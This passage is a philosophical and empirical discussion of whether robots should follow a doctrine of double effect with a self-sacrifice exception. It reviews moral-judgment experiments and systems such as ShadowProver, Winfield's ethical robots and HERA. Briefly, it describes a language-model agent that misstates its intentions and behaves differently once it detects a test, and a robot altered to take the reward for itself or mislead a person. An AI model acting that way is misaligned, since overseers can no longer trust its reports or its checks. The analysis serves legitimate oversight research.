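Govindarajulu and colleagues defend the doctrine partly by arguing that ordinary judgments follow it, so it is fair to test the exception against ordinary judgments too. The most direct evidence comes from *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015). In its first study, 122 students in India and the United States each read four dilemmas in which one death would save several people. Each dilemma resembled either the switch case or the footbridge case, and the person who would die was either the participant or somebody else. Participants rated their approval from 1 (completely disapprove) to 6 (completely approve).

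| Act | DDE | DDE* | Mean approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the threat onto another person | permits | permits | 3.98 |
| Divert the threat onto oneself | permits | permits | 3.87 |
| Push another person into its path | forbids | forbids | 3.31 |
| Jump into its path | forbids | permits | 3.78 |

The table's verdicts for DDE use the broad reading of a means and ignore the fault in the deletion test that affects diverting a trolley onto oneself. The ratings fit DDE* better than DDE, because the only act rated clearly lower is the one DDE* forbids. If people followed DDE on this reading, we would expect them to disapprove of jumping as much as pushing.

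But the ratings don't show whether participants judged an action permissible. All four averages lie within half a point of the scale's midpoint, 3.5. An average of 3.78 could come from people who find the jump permissible but unwise, or from a group divided over whether it is wrong. The 0.47-point gap between jumping and pushing is about a third of a standard deviation.

The second study tested whether people approve of any sacrifice that is a great loss to the agent, in which case they should also approve of sacrificing a close relative. Sachdeva and colleagues gave 422 students, most of them Iranian, seven dilemmas with a scale from −3 to 3. Average approval was 0.82 for sacrificing oneself, −0.14 for sacrificing a stranger and −0.67 for sacrificing a relative. This supports an exception that covers only the agent. DDE* does not predict the difference between the stranger and the relative,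 since it forbids using either. Sachdeva and colleagues also report that culture made no difference, but the F values they print for it (9.05 and 4.16) would normally be significant in a sample of this size, so there is probably an error.

In the third study, 186 people recruited online saw a picture and a description of somebody who jumped or pushed, either from the actor's point of view or from an onlooker's. They preferred jumping to pushing, by 4.44 to 3.47 on the six-point scale, when they saw the act from the actor's point of view, but not when they saw it from an onlooker's. DDE* doesn't predict this, because its verdict on an act is the same for the agent and for an onlooker. If the effect is real, it also weakens the case for using the rule in robots, since people who judge a robot's act are onlookers.

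The effect of point of view may not be real. Bahník and colleagues varied the point of view in a sample of 1,578 Czech university applicants and found no significant effect. They also cite two failed attempts, by Cova and colleagues and by Andow, to replicate an earlier finding that people judge actors and observers differently. None of these experiments repeated the third study exactly, and Bahník and colleagues used a dilemma without the physical contact of the footbridge case.

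Their experiments are the closest later test of the preference for self-sacrifice, and the preference depended on the question. In one dilemma, a submarine crew is running out of air, and releasing a hatch would let oxygen through but crush either the participant or a crewmate. When they asked 198 German speakers whether such an act was wrong, the odds of approving were about a third as high for sacrificing somebody else as for sacrificing oneself. Among 273 Americans, they were about half as high. When they asked whether one *should* do it, there was no difference in either group. The Czech applicants, who rated their agreement with statements about the hatch, leaned slightly the other way overall, with average approval of 4.01 for sacrificing the crewmate and 3.84 for sacrificing oneself. Their responses favored self-sacrifice only on the statement that the act was wrong, and that difference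 was not significant.

These results provide little evidence about the exception to C4, because in all of these dilemmas the death was a side effect, which both DDE and DDE* permit. They do show that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asking whether an act is wrong comes closest to asking whether it is permissible, and people judged harm to oneself most favorably on that question. But DDE* predicts no difference between harming oneself and harming someone else in such cases, so if this result holds up, people treat harm to themselves as special even when it is not a means.

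### Choosing between oneself and another

Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2011) asked participants about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. A switch can send it right, where it will kill one person, or left, where it will kill whoever is at the switch. Asked "What should you do?", 48 percent chose to kill the other person, about a third chose to die themselves and 18 percent chose to do nothing. When the question was about a man called Jesse, the figures were 43, 38 and 19 percent. DDE* permits both diversions and does not rank them, so it is compatible with almost any split between them.

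Thomson argues that in the three-way case, where the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself, he may not turn it onto the workman. She concludes that a bystander who would not sacrifice his own life may not sacrifice someone else's, even in the ordinary switch case, where he cannot sacrifice himself. Huebner and Hauser took their results as evidence against her. Di Nucci objected that her argument concerns what people should think about the ordinary case after considering the three-way one, and tested that with 152 people in 2011. Of those who answered the ordinary case first, 67 percent would turn the switch, compared with 39 percent of those who first considered sacrificing themselves.

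The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain. In a third group, people first considered a three-way choice between other people's lives, and 56 percent then turned the switch. Di Nucci concedes in a footnote that the difference between 56 and 39 percent is not statistically significant, so the presence of a third option might explain some of the drop. The participants also chose differently from Huebner and Hauser's. Among those who got the self-sacrifice question first, only 11 of 74 chose to die, and half chose to do nothing. Neither version of the doctrine can explain why thinking about one's own death should change the verdict on the ordinary switch case, which is unchanged.

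Other research suggests that people's willingness to sacrifice themselves depends on things that DDE* leaves out. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014), in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, observe that most people see the virtue in dying to save others but few endorse doing it. Sachdeva and colleagues cite earlier work by Swann's group in which Spanish participants approved of self-sacrifice to save other Spaniards more than to save Americans, whereas the 2017 utility function gives every death the same weight. But Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, found in a pooled sample of 1,418 people that those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more inclined to weigh lives, whether the sacrifice was their own or somebody else's. This is some reason to keep a single weighing condition for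 both, as DDE* does.

### Do people judge robots by the same rule?

All of these participants judged human beings. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) compared how people judge a human and a robot in a trolley dilemma where the agent could sacrifice one person to save four. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they judged the human less severely for doing nothing. The same paper cites a set of more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

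Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite Malle's experiment as a reason to model the doctrine rigorously, but it could also be a reason to doubt that the doctrine suits robots. They want robots to handle dilemmas as people expect. If people care mostly about what a robot achieves, they may not expect it to follow a rule with two clauses on intention and a ban on harmful means. The experiment does not settle this, because the one death in it was a side effect. Scheutz and Malle note this in a later study, in which the agent uses the one person as a means.

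In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80 percent of participants said that an agent should launch a missile strike, whether it was a drone pilot or an artificial agent. Only the blame they assigned depended on the kind of agent. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, so they do not simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. But these dilemmas are about which humans a robot should harm or save. DDE* differs from DDE only when the robot itself is the victim, and people might well care less about a robot's destruction than about a human hero's death.

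## What a robot would need to follow the rule

### Whose loss is it?

As the trolley example showed, a robot needs the exception only if its destruction has negative utility. In the 2017 simulations, only deaths have a utility, so a designer could remove the need for the exception by describing the wrecked robot as broken rather than dead.

If the designer gives the loss a negative value, the reason matters, because the exception covers only harm to the robot itself. The usual reason would be that the robot cost somebody money, but then its owner bears the loss. The deletion test counts that loss as a means, since nothing stops the trolley without the robot, and DDE* forbids the rescue. The exception applies only if the destruction is bad for the robot, which presupposes that the robot has interests of its own. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim that some machines already are artificial moral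 agents, according to *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023). But the ability to act rightly or wrongly does not imply that a machine can be harmed. The formal model does not address this question, because the utility function $\mu$ gives each fluent a number without specifying for whom it is good or bad.

Forbidding a rescue for the owner's sake seems wrong, and the problem is more with C4 than with the exception. C4 forbids any bad effect, however small, that serves as a means. If a broken window has a utility of −0.01, a firefighter may not break one to reach a child. A sensible fix would limit C4 to harms to people and leave property damage to the weighing in C2.

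Robots with other responsibilities raise a different problem. Suppose a robot lifeguard jumps in front of a trolley to save five people, and an hour later a swimmer drowns because nobody is watching the pool. DDE* forbids the jump if the horizon $H$ is long enough to include the drowning, because someone other than the robot is harmed, but permits it if $H$ is ten minutes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine, and they would even allow an infinite one. But with an infinite horizon, a useful robot could hardly ever sacrifice itself, because somebody would eventually suffer from its absence.

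A self-driving car may have a passenger. Suppose it can block a runaway truck that is about to hit five pedestrians, in a crash that would destroy the car and kill the passenger. If the car is worth nothing, the only bad effect is the passenger's death. The car would stop the truck just as well if it were empty, so the death is a side effect and DDE permits the crash. If the car has any value at all, its destruction is a bad effect that serves as a means, and the exception does not apply because the passenger dies too. Both versions of the doctrine then forbid the crash. Whether the car may kill its passenger thus depends on whether somebody has entered a small cost for the car, which is surely the wrong thing for it to depend on. (A manufacturer would probably give the car a duty to protect its passengers, in which case the crash would already fail C1.)

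### Permission and duty

DDE* permits a robot to sacrifice itself under certain conditions but does not require it to, so a robot that stands by the track and does nothing has not violated the rule. This fits the common view that dying for strangers goes beyond duty.

A duty can still come from elsewhere in the background. In the 2017 simulations, the agent had a duty to save both people on the track. If jumping is the only way to save them and DDE* permits the jump, a robot with that duty can fulfil it only by destroying itself. To keep the sacrifice optional, a designer would have to limit the duty to rescues the robot can survive. DCEC can express this limit because its obligation operator includes the condition under which a duty applies.

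### Building a compliant robot or checking an existing one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for their formalism. Engineers could build a robot from scratch that reasons in DCEC, or they could add a layer that checks the decisions of an existing system, much as a software verifier checks a program. The existing system could be a planner, a neural network or a mixture of several kinds, as long as it exposes enough information for the layer to check.

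Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two self-driving cars to show what information the layer needs. The cars have the same utility function and available actions. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. But the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although the two collisions look the same. The example works only if the utility function measures how good the outcomes are rather than what the car wants, since a car that likes killing dogs presumably wants different things from one that doesn't.

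Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't think the layer could work out a system's intentions from its utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach. They think intentions also depend, at a minimum, on the perceived chance of success, and they leave open how this combines with utility.

They therefore set a gray-box requirement. A checker must be able to establish at any time what the system intends, what it does not intend and what it is forbidden to do. A complete black box cannot meet this requirement because, even if it reported its intentions in words, the checker would be "relying on the system's honest reporting of its internal states".

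The warning applies to agents built on language models. Their developers can read every parameter, but none of the parameters is a written statement that the agent intends a dog to die. The reasons such an agent writes down are part of its output, and a car that intended to kill the dog could also write that it hit the dog only to spare the person. Its behavior in other situations would be better evidence. On an empty road, a car that had hit the dog only to spare the person would steer around a dog, while a car that intended to kill it would not. But this test fails if the car that intends to kill can tell that it is being tested.

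Planners are easier to check, because a person gives them their goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a version of their layer for STRIPS, a standard type of planner in which each action has preconditions and adds or removes certain facts. One effect counts as a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. This definition fails in the footbridge case. Pushing the bystander is a single-action plan, and the bystander's death is not a precondition of any action, so the death would not count as a means. They call the sketch preliminary, and it would need a better definition of means before anyone could use it to enforce C4.

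### Proving that an act is permissible

Once the layer has its information, it has to derive a verdict. ShadowProver does this by alternating between an ordinary prover and the rules for belief and obligation until it finds a proof or the rules add nothing new. In one example from Govindarajulu and colleagues, the premises are that John believes "happy" and that John believes "smiling", and the goal is to prove that John believes "happy and smiling". In the first round, shadowing replaces these three statements with unrelated symbols, so the ordinary prover fails. ShadowProver then combines the two statements inside John's beliefs and adds the result to the premises. In the second round, the goal is already a premise, so the proof is immediate.

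The loop may never end, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement follows in first-order logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this but are cautiously optimistic, since software verification works in practice despite the same difficulty. F3b holds if it cannot be proved that the agent intends a bad effect. A robot in front of a trolley would have to stop searching for a proof at some point. If it treated an unfinished search as showing that no proof exists, a robot with a slow prover would approve more acts than one with a fast prover. A safer layer would require a proof that the agent does not intend the harm. The gray-box requirement covers the information that such a proof would need.

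The 2019 paper uses a simplified calculus that cannot express the exception in DDE*. The calculus meets three of the paper's four requirements for a logic but has no de se beliefs. It also has no operator for knowledge, which the exception requires. Fuller versions of DCEC have a knowledge operator and some notation for self-reference, but the published algorithm does not cover the full rule. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave de se beliefs to future work, along with a proof that the algorithm is sound and complete.

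Two later papers from the group took up other problems. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, imagine an AI that guards guns. In one simulation, ShadowProver proves in less than a second that the AI must lock an attacker's gun. In the other, it proves in three seconds that the AI must not block a shot that kills the attacker and saves four law enforcement officers. The paper uses ordinary DDE, without the exception, so it doesn't require de se beliefs. It also extends the gray-box requirement to people, since the AI must find out what the person holding the gun intends. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), by the same three researchers, is about an agent that must solve an ethical problem using what other agents tell it.

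The group had already begun work on uncertainty in *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), which gives beliefs five levels of strength, from "acceptable" to "certain". What an agent perceives is certain, and a conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise. This could help the robot that is 99 percent sure it will be the only victim, because the exception could require a belief that is "beyond reasonable doubt", the third level, instead of knowledge. But the system covers only perception and belief, so it would have to be combined with the operators for intention and duty before it could support DDE*.

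The 2017 paper on double effect claims the first computational simulations of triple effect. But it simulates only the first two cases from the experiments of Hauser and colleagues, and the case it cites as a reason for triple effect is the third.

### Robots that put themselves at risk

Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built physical robots that protect others without proving anything about intentions. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) describes the first. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible action and predicts what will happen to itself and a nearby human. If the human is equally safe whichever action it takes, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human.

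In the experiments, a second robot played the human and headed for a virtual hole. The first robot intercepted it every time. When two robots played humans, the first robot saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to save at least one, but it sometimes turned back and forth between them until it was too late. Winfield had deliberately not programmed a rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists should decide what the rule should be.

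*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later experiment that came closer to self-sacrifice. It used two humanoid Nao robots, one standing in for a human, and labeled one of two small tables as dangerous. When the stand-in walked towards that table, the other robot could stop it only by getting in its way, and ended up nearer to the danger than the stand-in did. The robot ignores its own safety whenever it predicts a safety score of 0.75 or less for the human, which with the published settings means that the human would stop within about 36 centimeters of the danger. The experiment shows that a real robot can accept a predicted risk to itself to protect somebody, although the danger was only a label and could not damage it. In another trial, the robot approached the dangerous table because the stand-in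 had ordered it to. DDE* would forbid that unless obedience were valuable enough to satisfy C2.

Winfield's rule also makes self-sacrifice a duty, because it allows the robot only the actions that are best for the human. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the rule with harm scores of 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole, and gave humans priority over robots. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to confirm that the robot follows these priorities. The robot will therefore fall into the hole to spare a human a collision. If we treat the scores as utilities, this act has a net value of −6, and DDE* forbids it. Dennis and colleagues concede that their language cannot put avoiding a very bad outcome for the robot ahead of avoiding a minor one for a human. Their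 proof also takes the simulation's predictions as given, so it doesn't test whether they are correct.

Such a robot is easy to corrupt. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a robot to help a stand-in for a human find which of two buttons was correct. Changing one line of code made the robot take the reward for itself, and another change to the same line made it point to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A layer that enforces DDE* would have a similar weak point, since an attacker could reverse the signs in its utility function. Bringsjord and colleagues hope to prevent such tampering by building the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter.

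### Double effect in causal models

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes HERA, a software library that implements double effect, utilitarianism and other principles. A modeler lists the possible actions and consequences, writes an equation for what causes each consequence, and adds the utilities and the agent's intentions. A harm counts as a means if the good effect would not have happened without it.

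Lindner and colleagues tested the principle on three dilemmas:

- **Trolley:** HERA permits turning the switch.
- **Lie:** A care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will be scrapped unless he exercises. HERA forbids the lie because his false belief is what gets him to exercise.
- **Boat:** The crew of an overloaded boat can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest one overboard. HERA permits it, because he would drown anyway and so the crew's act does not count as a cause of his death.

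Their robot, IMMANUEL, can also explain which condition an act violates. HERA can represent uncertainty about values. In one example, a robot has no information about whether deaths and cakes are good or bad. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, its confidence that double effect permits killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A robot could use the same method when it is uncertain how much its own destruction matters.

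HERA would probably permit the jump in front of the trolley without needing an exception. In the simplest model, the jump causes both the robot's destruction and the rescue. If the robot jumped but survived, the two people would still live, so the destruction is a side effect. But the same equations describe pushing a bystander, and HERA would permit that too unless the modeler specified that the bystander's death saves the two people. HERA therefore checks whether the plan needs the harm, as defenders of the soldier on the grenade do, rather than whether it needs the victim, as the deletion test does.

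A modeler who rewrote the equations to forbid the push would also forbid the jump, and would then need something like DDE*'s exception to permit the jump. HERA cannot express that exception because, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, its models "do not contain agents explicitly". The models can represent that an act causes harm, but not that it harms the robot performing it.
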